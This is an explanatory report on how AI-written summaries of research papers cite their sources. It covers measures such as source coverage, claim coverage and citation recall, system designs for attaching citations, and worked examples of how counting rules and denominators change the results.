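# Citation coverage and attribution in AI summaries of research literature

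## What does it mean for a summary to cover and cite its sources?

A cited summary condenses a set of documents and marks which document each statement is based on. Researchers have long written such summaries as literature reviews and related-work sections of papers. Language models now write them too, using research papers that a user provides or that the system finds itself. The model's summary usually cites some of the papers and omits others.

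A system's input set is the N documents that it receives, or retrieves and reads, before it writes. These documents are part of the prompt, which is all the instructions and material the model gets for one response. The prompt and response together must fit into the context window, the most text the model can process at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters each in English.

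A model's context window limits how much of each paper it can read. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) ran a small model on a laptop with a window of 8,192 tokens and supplied an average of 17.7 research papers per task. The model received at most the first 1,500 characters of each paper. That is about 6,600 tokens for an average task, and a brief of some 1,500 tokens nearly fills the rest of the window. The first 1,500 characters of a paper hold its title and abstract, so the model had little else to draw on. Larger models accept far longer prompts, but the system around them may still supply only abstracts. In *RWGBench*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only the titles and abstracts of the papers it was to cite. A summary of forty papers can therefore be based on forty abstracts, in which case a detail that appears only in a methods section cannot have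 come from the input.

When the user does not choose the papers, a retrieval step ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match a query and passes the best matches to the model. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the methods that use outside sources, 58% retrieve them before writing and 20% take them from the user's prompt. A deep research agent searches, reads and writes over many steps without further instruction.

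A summary can also omit a paper because the search didn't find it. When Chaganti used a search to choose the papers, it found only 43% of those that human authors had cited on the same topic. The model then cited more than 90% of the papers the search found. Omitting a paper that the search missed is a retrieval failure rather than a citation failure.

A citation appears in the text as a marker, most often a bracketed number. A marker that links a particular claim to a particular source is an in-text attribution. A list of references at the end doesn't show which source supports which claim.

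### Source coverage, claim coverage and support

Suppose a model is given 40 papers and writes a 20-sentence summary, with one claim per sentence. Fifteen of the sentences cite at least one paper, and together they cite 18 distinct papers. A reader checks the cited papers and finds that they establish the claim in 12 of the 15 sentences.

Source coverage is the share of the input set that the text cites at least once, which in the example is 18 of 40 sources, or 45%. Claim coverage is the share of claims that carry a citation, here 15 of 20, or 75%. A source supports a claim when its content is enough to establish the claim. Citation recall is the share of all claims that are fully supported by the sources they cite, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The five uncited claims count against citation recall even if they are true. Some studies count only the cited claims, which here would give a higher figure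 of 12 of 15, or 80%. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they accompany. Calculating it requires a count of individual citations, which the example doesn't include.

The first share is a fraction of papers and the other two are fractions of sentences, so an edit can change one of them a lot while barely changing the others.

| Change to the example summary | Source coverage | Claim coverage | Citation recall |
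|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18/40 = 45% | 15/20 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Delete the five uncited sentences | 18/40 = 45% | 15/15 = 100% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Add one vague sentence that cites the 22 missing papers without support from them | 40/40 = 100% | 16/21 = 76% | 12/21 = 57% |
| Shuffle the markers among the cited sentences until none fits | 18/40 = 45% | 15/20 = 75% | 0/20 = 0% |

Measurements on real systems also show that high source coverage can accompany low support scores. Xie and colleagues took 100 published machine-learning papers and asked models to write the related-work section of each. In one condition, they supplied exactly the papers cited in the original section, about 25 per section. GPT-5.5 cited between 65% and 97% of them, depending on the method. A plain prompt gave the highest source coverage, 97%, and the lowest support score, 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt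 that stressed grounding each statement in the numbered abstracts gave 77% and 0.67. The human-written sections had a support score of 0.87. Over 52 combinations of model, method and search, the rank correlation between recovering the original citations and the support score was −0.13, close to no relation. The support score is rough because it compares each citing sentence with the cited abstract only, so a correct claim from the body of a paper can earn half marks.

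Chaganti's small model shows a similar split. Given the papers that human authors had cited, it cited 60 to 63% of them and left 58 to 64% of its sentences without any citation. When it received 1,500 characters of each paper instead of 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 37% to 58%, while source coverage fell from 63% to 60%. Chaganti therefore argues against reporting citation quality as a single score. An automatic judge decided what counted as support, and nobody checked its decisions against human readers on these papers, though a second judge found the same rise. Both studies used research papers and show that the quantities are separate, but neither deliberately varied the number of papers, so they don't show how each quantity changes as that number grows.

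Even when nearly every claim has a citation, the cited text can fail to support the claim fully. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions and asked them to support every claim with a verbatim quotation. All the models worked from the same retrieved sections of four clinical guidelines, rather than from research papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations alone fully supported only 37.1%. In one case, the model advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quoted passage recommended the aspirin without giving the week. When a judge model searched the rest of the sections that Claude had received, the supported share rose to 85.1%. Most of the missing evidence was in the input, but Claude had quoted too little of it. Any figure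 for support therefore depends on how much of the source the checker consults.

Even when the cited sources support every claim in a summary, the model may not have drawn the claims from them. It may state something it learned in training and then cite a paper that happens to agree. Attribution faithfulness means that the model drew the claim from the source it cites, which can't be established by counting citation markers.

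Papers use these terms in different ways. Schreieder and colleagues, who counted 300 evaluation metrics in the work they surveyed, criticize the inconsistent terminology. Zhang and colleagues use "citation coverage" for what this report calls claim coverage. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tests systems that search for papers and write related-work sections, uses "claim coverage" for the share of sentences that the cited sources fully support, which is closer to citation recall as defined here. Its "reference coverage" is the share of important papers on a human author's list that the system finds, so the denominator comes from that list rather than the input set. Xie and colleagues also measure "citation recall" against the human list, so it equals source coverage only in the condition where that list and the input set are the same.

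### When every paper should appear

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on the kind of text the reader wanted. *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications* (Fu and Schneider, 2025) distinguishes the systematic review, which synthesises all the available evidence on a question, from the narrative review section found in most papers and grant applications.

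*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets an explicit standard for systematic reviews. Its 27-item reporting checklist was designed mainly for reviews of health interventions but can be used more widely. Item 17 is "Cite each included study and present its characteristics." This applies only to the studies that remain after reviewers screen a large set of search results against criteria fixed in advance. For the rest, item 16a requires reviewers to report the numbers from search to inclusion, and item 16b requires them to cite studies that might seem to qualify but were excluded, and to explain why.

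Schreieder and colleagues followed the PRISMA protocol for their survey. Their search found 805 papers after they removed duplicates, and they kept 134 after screening. An appendix table lists all 134, so the survey covers every paper it included, or 17% of the 805 found.

The same holds for the 40-paper example. If a user has already screened the papers and all 40 meet the criteria, a summary that names 18 omits 22, and readers cannot tell whether their findings agreed with the rest. If the 40 are raw search results and only 18 meet the criteria, 45% coverage may be right, provided the summary also accounts for the exclusions. Duplicate publication also complicates the count. Page and colleagues distinguish a study from its reports, because one trial can produce a protocol, a conference abstract and two journal articles. Forty documents might describe 35 studies, and a summary that cited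 one report per study would then include every study with a source coverage of 88%.

A summary also needs to do more than name each study. PRISMA calls for reporting each included study's characteristics, risk of bias and results. The vague sentence in the table above, with 22 citations at its end, would bring source coverage to 100% without reporting any of these details.

A narrative review cites only a selection of the literature. Xie and colleagues say that a related-work section positions one particular paper among earlier ones, whereas a survey aims to cover a topic fairly comprehensively. Patel and colleagues asked computer science doctoral students to label the references in published related-work sections. By majority vote, the students labeled half of the references "not important", meaning that the author could have omitted the reference or substituted another. If a model's summary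 leaves out such a paper, a competent author might have left it out too.

A narrow question can also lower source coverage. If a user asks about side effects and only 12 of the 40 papers report any, a summary that cites those 12 is complete even though its source coverage is 30%.

Deciding what to cite is harder when sources repeat one another. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system for news articles, where many sources often report the same fact. The system merges equivalent claims from different articles and keeps the links to all of them, so a summary can state a fact once and cite several sources for it. Citing the repeated sources matters more in research, where a second trial with the same result is new evidence, than in news, where the tenth copy of an agency report adds little. A research summary that cites only the first trial understates how well established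 the finding is.

The freedom to select sources can also be abused. Fu and Schneider point out that researchers have strong incentives to cherry-pick when writing a literature review section, since it must justify their own project. A source coverage of 45% does not show whether the missing papers were irrelevant or inconvenient. A longer reference list does not show that the selection was fair, either. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers written with help from language models cite more references, on a broader range of topics, than recent papers written without it, but cautions that this does not necessarily indicate deeper synthesis. It adds that human authors also write incomplete reviews and cite for decoration.

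### Omission and fabrication

Source coverage measures omission, where a model receives a paper but does not cite it in the text it writes. Public concern about citations from language models has centred on a different failure, fabrication, where the model cites works that do not exist.

Models are especially prone to fabricating references when they have no documents to work from and must rely on their training. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to reconstruct the citation records of 50 papers. It produced 53 records, none of which matched any of the 638 in the reference data, although a mismatch does not prove that every title was invented. Models are also bad at telling whether a reference is real. *GhostCite* (2026) gave models 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The most accurate model classified 56 of the 100 correctly,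 but it recognised only six of the valid ones.

A model has much less room to invent citations when the set of input papers is fixed. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, each marker is the number of a supplied paper, so if the prompt contains 40 papers, a program can discard a marker numbered 57. A marker can still point to a real paper that has no bearing on the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of web-based reports from 14 models, found that the links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three properties it tested. People make this error too. Fu and Schneider cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which 25.4% of citations in medical journals misrepresented their source.

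Readers can catch a fabricated reference by looking it up, and a misused one by checking the cited paper. They can detect an omitted paper only if they have the list of papers the AI was given to summarize.

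## How do summarisation systems attach citations to their inputs?

A summarisation system can choose the source for a claim while writing the claim, or look for one afterwards. It can also write the whole summary in one pass, or split the work into stages that each process only part of the input set. Both choices affect where in the process a paper can be left out.

Most published methods choose their evidence before generating text. Schreieder and colleagues, who searched the literature in February 2025, counted 126 approaches that draw on documents outside the model. Of these, 58% retrieve documents first, 20% take them from the prompt, 18% generate text first and find evidence afterwards, and 4% search while generating text. Another 25 approaches rely only on what the model learned in training, so they have no input documents. Methods that generate text first appear mostly in question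 answering, while summarisation research more often puts the documents in the prompt. These figures count research methods, not everyday use. Only five of the 134 papers date from 2025, so the figures don't show how common deep research agents are.

### Writing the markers with the text

In direct generation, the model receives a single prompt containing the question, the instructions and a numbered list of papers, with as much of each paper's text as the system supplies. It writes the summary token by token, including the citation markers. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of source as local, depending on the evidence supplied and the text written so far. Unless the instructions ask for it, no later step checks which papers have not been cited. Once the summary is written, a program matches the numbers to the papers and builds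 the reference list.

Schreieder and colleagues note that a standard retrieval system needs an added mechanism to cite its documents. In 78% of the studies they surveyed, researchers used prompts to steer the model, and in 45% they trained it; some did both. *C²-Cite* (2026), which describes a training method, points out that prompting depends on how well the model follows the requested format. Commercial interfaces can return more than a bracketed number. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI supplies the address and title of each web page cited in a search-based answer, along with the positions of the first and last characters of the text that relies on it. A program can then count the cited sources without interpreting the prose.

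### Writing first and citing afterwards

In post-hoc attribution, the model first drafts a text without citations, either from the input set or from its training alone. A second pass then searches the available documents for a match for each claim and attaches a marker to the claim. Some systems also rewrite claims they find no support for. *C²-Cite* describes others that skip the text search and trace each claim through the model's internal signals, such as which parts of the prompt it weighted most while writing.

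In this design, the second pass can cite a paper only if the draft already contains a matching claim. If the draft never mentions side effects, the second pass cannot cite a paper about them. When three trials report the same finding, however, a search for support may return all three, which raises source coverage without changing the content of the summary.

The second pass can also cite a paper that played no part in the draft. Markers written along with the text can have the same problem, since a model's account of its sources may be wrong. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) describes a test with eight input papers, in which the researchers removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the same text changed. The papers whose removal changed the predictions most were not always the ones the model reported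 as its sources.

Saxena and colleagues compared the two orders on four datasets, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They define coverage as the share of citations in a dataset's answer key that appear in the output, which differs from source coverage. Their correctness measure combines precision and recall against the same key.

| Dataset | Citing while writing: coverage / correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage / correctness |
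|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work, but their comparison is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The methods differed in how they retrieved and checked evidence as well as in timing. The definitions are also hard to reconcile with the numbers. Recall is defined in nearly the same words as coverage, but the two must measure different things, because a recall of 27% on FEVER would have limited the correctness score to 43%.

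REASONS is the only one of the four datasets that focuses on scientific literature, and the two orders performed almost equally on it. Its task was to find the citation for a single sentence, so it resembles only one step in writing a summary. None of the comparisons deliberately varied the number of input documents.

A second pass can also attach a claim to the wrong part of a source. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which used video and audio, the second pass found support for descriptive details that the first had left uncited, but on instructional videos it linked specific technical steps to generic opening frames. A research paper's introduction could cause the same kind of error because it mentions the topic of many claims without giving the evidence for them.

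### Dividing the work into stages

A survey of hundreds of papers is too much for one prompt and one response, so specialised survey-writing systems divide the job. *AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that many later ones build on or are compared with. It retrieves 1,200 abstracts on the topic and drafts an outline from them. For each subsection, it selects 60 papers, and a model writes the text from the first 1,500 tokens of each. The model cites papers by title, and a program replaces each title with the closest one in the database. A model is then prompted separately to compare the claims with the cited papers and correct or remove citations that don't fit.

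*LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2026) keeps this sequence but starts from a fixed list of references. The system plans an outline from at most 50 of them, aiming for about eight sections with four subsections each. For each subsection, a search ranks the references by how well they match its description and passes on at most a quarter of the list, with a minimum of 3 papers and a maximum of 150. The model writes about 1,000 words per subsection. An editing step then smooths the assembled text, and a reviewing step can send an outline or section back up to three times. Here too, the model cites full titles rather than numbers, because a title's meaning helps it keep track of the paper. A program later converts the titles to numbers and deletes any titles that match none of the supplied papers.

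*SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) adds steps before and after drafting. It searches several databases, groups the results by topic, and uses the citations between papers to favour influential ones. It extracts information from full papers where it can download them, then revises the draft against a checklist drawn from published peer reviews. Of the five earlier survey-writing systems in the paper's comparison, four searched a single source and only one used full texts.

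Suppose paper 23 of the 40 in the earlier example reports a trial relevant to the question. The table shows how a single prompt and a staged writer would each handle that paper. The entries are based on how the systems work, not on counts of lost papers.

| Step | How a single prompt can lose paper 23 | How a staged writer can lose paper 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | The user or a search leaves the paper out | A search ranks the paper too low |
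| Loading | The list is too long for the context window, or the excerpt lacks the finding | The excerpt or abstract lacks the finding |
| Planning | No separate step | The outline has no heading that fits the trial |
| Assigning | No separate step | The paper falls below the cut-off for every subsection |
| Drafting | The model reaches the requested length without using the paper | Each model that receives the paper cites others instead |
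| Marking | The model reports the finding with no number or the wrong one | The model garbles the title, and the program deletes it or matches it to another paper |
| Merging | No separate step | An edit removes the only sentence that cites the paper |
| Checking | A program discards a malformed marker | A checking prompt wrongly judges that the paper doesn't support the claim |

Some of these losses affect only the citation. If the model reports the trial's result but cites it as "22" instead of "23", the summary includes the finding, but the paper still counts as omitted. If the outline has no place for the trial, its result is probably missing from the summary too.

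LiRA's limits make the assignment of papers to subsections depend on the size of the input set. With 40 papers, all of them can inform the outline, and each subsection receives up to 10. Across 32 subsections, that gives up to 320 places, or eight per paper on average, but the search doesn't distribute them evenly. A paper on the central topic may reach most subsections, while one on a side topic may rank outside the top 10 for every subsection and be assigned to none. With 200 papers, at least 150 have no influence on the outline, although each subsection can still receive up to 50.

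A system that writes in stages doesn't necessarily cite fewer papers, even though it has more steps at which it can drop one. It considers each paper again for each subsection, and 32 subsections of 1,000 words give it far more room than one ordinary response. Go and colleagues tested several designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on the reference lists of 250 published reviews, half of them in computer science and half from other fields. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both irrelevant and missing citations, LiRA reached 0.76 on the computer science reviews and 0.73 on the others. AutoSurvey reached at most 0.63, and a single prompt also did worse than LiRA. The score doesn't isolate source coverage, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the length of the lists. They also could not find the evidence-based drafting described in AutoSurvey's paper in its released code, so the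 published account may not match the software that other researchers run.

### Agents that build their own input set

A deep research agent starts with a question and no documents. It uses what it reads to choose its next search, so its input set is complete only when it stops. Search results that the agent never opened are not part of the set.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes a design that adds citations after the report is written. A lead agent plans the work and gives several subagents separate research tasks. The subagents search the web, assess the results and return their findings. The lead agent combines these findings and can order more searches. Once it has enough information, the system passes the findings and the report to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and decides where in the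 report the citations belong.

In this design, a paper can go uncited for several reasons. A subagent may open it but leave it out of the findings, so the lead agent never receives its contents. The lead agent may receive the finding but not use it. If the finding reaches the report, the citation agent may still cite another page that contains the same information.

Agents can also cite a review instead of the original study it describes. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 systems the same 100 topics from ten disciplines and let each system find its own literature. Every topic came from a published human-written survey. Deep research agents from Google and Alibaba produced about 200 of the resulting texts, and 93 of those cited or reused the survey that the researchers had chosen for comparison. An agent that relies on a survey can report a trial's result and cite only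 the survey. Because the trial was never in the agent's input set, a measure of source coverage would not count it as missing.

The reference list at the end of an agent's report may not match its input set. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, an independent tester's notes on GPT-4o, records that OpenAI's interface can return a list of every web address consulted, separate from the pages cited in the answer. If a product prints that full list as its references, counting the entries will give a source coverage of 100%, whatever the text cites. If it prints only the cited pages, the reader can't tell how many others the agent read.

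Guo and colleagues also compared the number of in-text citations and the number of listed references with those in human-written surveys. The two ratios differed for Google's Gemini Deep Research, but this doesn't show that the list contained uncited works, because a text can cite one source many times.

### What a marker points to

A marker can point to a whole document, a passage or a single sentence. Among the studies that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs. Only 12% cite sentences and 2% cite individual tokens, though use of these finer units is growing faster. The bracketed number in an ordinary literature review points to a whole paper, so the reader has to find the relevant lines. The choice of unit makes little difference to counting source coverage, because a program can trace a cited sentence back to its paper, but it matters more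 for checking whether the source supports the claim.

The number of citations allowed per claim limits source coverage. Schreieder and colleagues found that 64% of studies allow several citations for one claim. If a system allows only one, a 20-sentence summary with one claim per sentence can cite at most 20 papers, or 50% of a 40-paper set. With two citations per claim, the same summary could cite all 40.

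Developers often favour sentence-level citations because readers can check them quickly. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cite well at that level. The researchers divided each source text into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences and asked four open-weight models to answer a question and cite the chunks. The models always saw the complete text, and only the divisions changed. The 585 questions covered material such as Wikipedia articles, government reports and everyday chat queries, with average lengths of 4,600 to 17,500 words. The researchers did not test summaries of sets of research papers or vary the number of documents.

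A citation to an eight-sentence chunk covers eight times as much text as a citation to one sentence. To control for this, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total, for example 16 to 31 sentences. An automatic judge assessed what share of the cited chunks contained anything relevant and whether the cited chunks together supported the statement. Each statement's score combined these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 200 statements, the judge's combined score exactly matched the human one 81% of the time.

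The best chunk size was larger than the smallest available in all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. In 12 of them, it was four or eight sentences. Moving from the smallest chunk size to the best raised the citation score by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. The largest gain was for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B when it cited 16 to 31 sentences, where its score rose from 0.393 with two-sentence chunks to 0.773 with eight-sentence chunks. Across all the statements from each model, answer correctness changed by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

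The best chunk size also depended on the task. When Llama-70B cited the same amount of text, four-sentence chunks worked best for questions that combined facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 16-sentence chunks worked best for summaries of government reports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how evidence is spread through a text. One sentence may name a person while the next gives the relationship that the claim is about, so citing only the first is not enough. Very large chunks bring in irrelevant material, which may make the right evidence harder for the model to find.

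The scoring rule accounts for part of the gain. A chunk counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant, so a 16-sentence chunk qualifies more easily than a two-sentence one. The researchers reply that support from all the cited chunks together, which this rule can't inflate, fell at the largest size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That explains why the score eventually drops, but not why it rises at first. Better evidence is that when the two largest models cited 16 to 31 sentences, support itself was highest at eight sentences per chunk. The comparison also involves different statements at each chunk size. Llama-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences in total for 339 statements with one-sentence chunks and for 1,077 with eight-sentence chunks. Claims for which a model cites nine or ten separate sentences may be harder to support.

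The experiment didn't measure how long readers take to check a citation, so sentence-level markers may still save them time. They would save less if the model cites many irrelevant sentences. When the models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30 to 39% of those sentences were relevant.

How the citation unit affects research summaries probably depends on how much of each paper the system supplies. An abstract often has about eight sentences, so a marker for the whole abstract points to a chunk of roughly the size that worked well in the experiment. A full paper has hundreds of sentences, far more than the largest chunk tested, so a marker for a particular passage seems the better choice. However, the experiment did not test this on sets of papers.

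## How is the share of cited sources measured?

Source coverage, the share of the input set that a summary cites, is a simple fraction:

source coverage = number of distinct valid inputs cited in the text ÷ N

"Distinct" means a paper counts once even if the text cites it ten times. "Valid" means the citation marker leads to a document the system received. Both conditions take some work to apply. Researchers also often use "coverage" to mean a different fraction.

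### Counting the cited papers

Suppose a model receives 40 numbered papers and writes a summary with the markers [2], [3–7], [5, 9], [12] and [57]. The summary's reference list also includes paper 20, which has no marker in the text. Papers 12 and 31 are the preprint and the journal version of one article.

| Counting rule, each added to the one above | Papers counted | Source coverage |
|---|---|---|
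| Read only single numbers in brackets | 2, 12, 57 | 3/40 = 7.5% |
| Expand ranges and lists | 2 to 7, 9, 12, 57 | 9/40 = 22.5% |
| Drop the number that matches no input | 2 to 7, 9, 12 | 8/40 = 20% |
| Merge the two versions of one article | 2 to 7, 9, 12 | 8/39 = 20.5% |
| Count the list entry that has no marker | 2 to 7, 9, 12, 20 | 9/39 = 23.1% |

The largest error comes from misreading citation markers. A program that recognises only single numbers misses six of the eight valid papers. A program that accepts every bracketed range can count papers the summary didn't cite, because medical papers often print confidence intervals in square brackets, so "[3–7]" may be a range of values. Author-and-year markers need to be checked against the input list, since "Smith 2021" may match two papers. Interfaces that return citations as structured data avoid most of these problems.

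Merging duplicates changes both the number of cited sources and the total number of sources. Even if the text had cited papers 12 and 31 separately, they would count as one cited source after merging.

Invented references need a separate check. *InsightRAG* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific surveys, reports a "Verifiable Reference Rate", the number of reference entries that could be matched divided by the number extracted. A list of 50 entries with 45 matches scores 90%. Source coverage counts only matches with the input set, so citing a real paper that the model remembers from training but that nobody supplied does not increase it.

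Studies also differ on what counts as a reference. *InsightRAG* counts the entries in the reference list. *SurveyGen-I* (2025), another survey-writing system, counts distinct cited works and also divides the number of unique citation markers by the length of the text, excluding the reference section. A system can raise the reference-list count by adding works it never cites in the text, so it makes sense to base source coverage on the text and report uncited entries separately.

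### Choosing the denominator

When a user supplies the papers, N is easy to establish. When an agent finds its own papers, N can be defined in several ways. Suppose the agent's searches return 120 papers and it opens 40, of which 25 are relevant to the question. Its report cites 18 of the 40, including 16 of the 25 relevant ones. A human expert's review of the same topic has 30 important references, of which the agent opened 12 and cited 9.

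| Denominator | Share cited | Possible reasons for a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the search returned | 18/120 = 15% | The agent opened few of the results, or read papers without citing them |
| Papers the agent opened | 18/40 = 45% | The agent read papers without citing them |
| Relevant papers among those opened | 16/25 = 64% | The agent left out papers that bear on the question |
| The expert's important references | 9/30 = 30% | The search missed papers, the report left them out, or the agent cited good alternatives |

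The second row is source coverage as this report defines it. The third row is often more useful to a reader, but someone has to judge relevance, and the result depends on how strict that person is. A lenient judge who counted 32 of the 40 papers as relevant, including all 18 cited ones, would get 56%. In the fourth row, the agent could score at most 40% from the papers it read, because it opened only 12 of the expert's references.

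Patel and colleagues use the fourth kind of denominator for the reference coverage score in DeepScholar-Bench. Their main test set has 63 computer science papers, whose related-work sections cite an average of 23 works. OpenAI's DeepResearch scored 18.7% in 2025. If about half of the 23 references are important, 18.7% is roughly two of the eleven or twelve important papers. The score doesn't measure how many papers DeepResearch read and then left out.

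*SurGE* (2025) takes the same approach with the full reference lists of expert-written surveys and calls the result recall. It treats each list as the best available stand-in for expert consensus on the core literature but does not assume the list is complete.

In *SurveyForge*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure with the opposite denominator. They count the references that a generated survey shares with the topic's list in SurveyBench, a set of about 100 human-written surveys on ten computer science topics, then divide by the number of references in the generated survey. They say that a higher rate means better coverage of key literature, but the fraction measures precision, the share of the generated survey's references that are on the list.

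The two fractions can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose the benchmark list has 200 papers. A system that cites ten papers, all on the list, scores 100% on the SurveyBench measure but has found only 5% of the listed literature. A system that cites 200 papers, 100 of them on the list, scores 50% but has found half of the listed literature. *SurveyGraph* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean "reference coverage" of 0.521 on four SurveyBench topics with a limit of eight papers. Under the SurveyBench definition, this means that about half of the papers collected were on the list, not that eight papers covered half of the literature.

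"Coverage" can also refer to the text instead of the references. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvergeWriter*, tested systems that write long articles from a collection of Wikipedia pages. Their "Coverage %" is the share of an article's paragraphs supported by the collection. For each paragraph, a program retrieves the two most similar documents, and a model judges whether at least one supports it. The paper also reports the average number of documents cited, which ranged from 3.6 to 6.0 for the four comparison systems with a 14-billion-parameter model. A reader can't convert those counts into source coverage without knowing how many documents each system read.

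### Detecting a source without a marker

Counting citation markers misses a paper if the summary reports its finding without citing it. It also gives full credit to a paper that the summary cites but hardly uses. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead look for the sources' content in the summary. They use a trained model to estimate the probability of textual entailment, which holds between two texts if the second must be true whenever the first is.

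The method first splits each summary sentence into simple statements and removes redundant ones. It then divides every input document into chunks of 100 words and compares each chunk with each statement, which gives a probability. A document's score for a statement is the highest probability among its chunks, and its coverage probability is the average of its scores over all statements. For 40 papers of 6,000 words each and a summary with 20 statements, this takes 48,000 comparisons.

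The test gives a probability for each document, so counting covered papers requires a cut-off. For example, one could count a paper if it entails at least one statement with a probability above 0.9. The test also can't establish which paper the model relied on when several report the same finding.

Li and colleagues designed the method to test whether summaries treat groups of documents fairly. Their "Equal Coverage" score is the average gap between each group's mean coverage probability and the mean for all documents, so zero means perfectly even coverage. For example, if six positive reviews average 0.30 and two negative reviews average 0.10, the mean for all eight is 0.25. The positive group differs from it by 0.05 and the negative group by 0.15, giving a score of 0.10.

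A second score, "Coverage Parity", measures whether a system consistently favours the same groups across many summaries. It averages each group's differences with their plus and minus signs, so the score is near zero if a system favours positive reviews in one summary and negative reviews in the next, but not if it always favours the same side. For research papers, the groups could be trials that found an effect and trials that found none.

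In an older approach, the mix of information in a summary was supposed to match the mix in the input. Li and colleagues object that this rewards repetition. If many reviews praise a hotel's view, a summary would have to mention the view several times. Under Equal Coverage, one sentence can count for every document that makes the point, which suits research literatures in which many papers report the same result. The researchers tested the scores on reviews, tweets and news articles, in sets of four to 30 documents. They used the set sizes that came with the datasets, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of set size.

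In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to web search by treating each cited page as its own group. They analysed summaries for 1,100 queries from each of two systems, GPT-4o mini with web search and Google's AI Overviews. Google's summaries cited 5.0 pages on average, and GPT-4o mini's cited 2.7. When Google's summaries cited social media or forum pages, those pages had a coverage probability 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited alongside them. Counting markers would have given those pages the same weight as the rest.

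The average coverage probability was 0.447 for Google and 0.500 for GPT. On the 338 queries where both systems produced a summary that could be scored, the averages were 0.440 and 0.500. Coverage probability estimates how many of the summary's statements each page supports. It doesn't measure how much of the page reaches the summary, so it doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that Google cites more pages but uses each one less thoroughly. For example, five pages that each contribute different facts will have a lower average than three pages that repeat one another.

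Long documents also have an advantage in the scores because they have more chunks that could match a statement. The main analysis took the highest value among a document's chunks, and pages under 200 words scored well below average. When the researchers averaged over the chunks instead, on a subsample, the deficit for short pages fell from 21.7 points to 1.1 for Google, and went from 14.8 points to a surplus of 1.8 for GPT. The same problem would arise with research papers if a system received the full text of some and only the abstracts of others.

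### Comparing citations with support

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) records citations and factual support in two separate matrices, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites. The factual-support matrix marks which sources support each statement, whether or not the statement cites them. A language model reads the sources and fills in the factual-support matrix.

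The table below combines the two for an invented summary with five claims and six input papers. C means the claim cites the paper, and S means the paper supports the claim.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 | Paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | C, S | S | | | | |
| Claim B | C, S | C, S | | | | |
| Claim C | | | C, S | | | |
| Claim D | | | S | C | | |
| Claim E | | | | | S | |

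The summary cites four of the six papers, 1 to 4, so source coverage is 67%. Papers 1, 2, 3 and 5 each support at least one claim. Claim D cites paper 4 when it should cite paper 3, and claim E matches paper 5 without citing it. Counting citation markers and testing for entailment would therefore both give 67%, but for different sets of papers.

The DeepTRACE measures can be calculated from the same table. The share of uncited sources is two out of six, or 33%, because papers 5 and 6 have no C. Citation accuracy is the share of citations with support, four out of five. Citation thoroughness is the share of support links that the summary cites, four out of seven. When the listed sources are exactly the inputs, the share of uncited sources is one minus source coverage. The paper's formula for this share has the number of cited sources as the numerator, but its worked example uses the number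 of uncited sources.

Source necessity is the share of sources needed to support every claim that has any support. Here papers 1, 3 and 5 are enough, so necessity is three out of six, or 50%. Paper 2 is unnecessary because paper 1 supports the same two claims. A low score can be a sign of a padded reference list, but replications also lower the score because they count as redundant.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe a method for calculating necessity that doesn't match this definition. The method finds a minimum vertex cover using an algorithm that pairs items from two groups. The result is the largest number of claims that can each be paired with a different supporting paper. For the table above, the result is four, because claims A and B can be paired with papers 1 and 2, but the smallest group of papers that supports all the claims has three members. The published necessity figures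 may therefore be too high if the researchers ran the algorithm as described.

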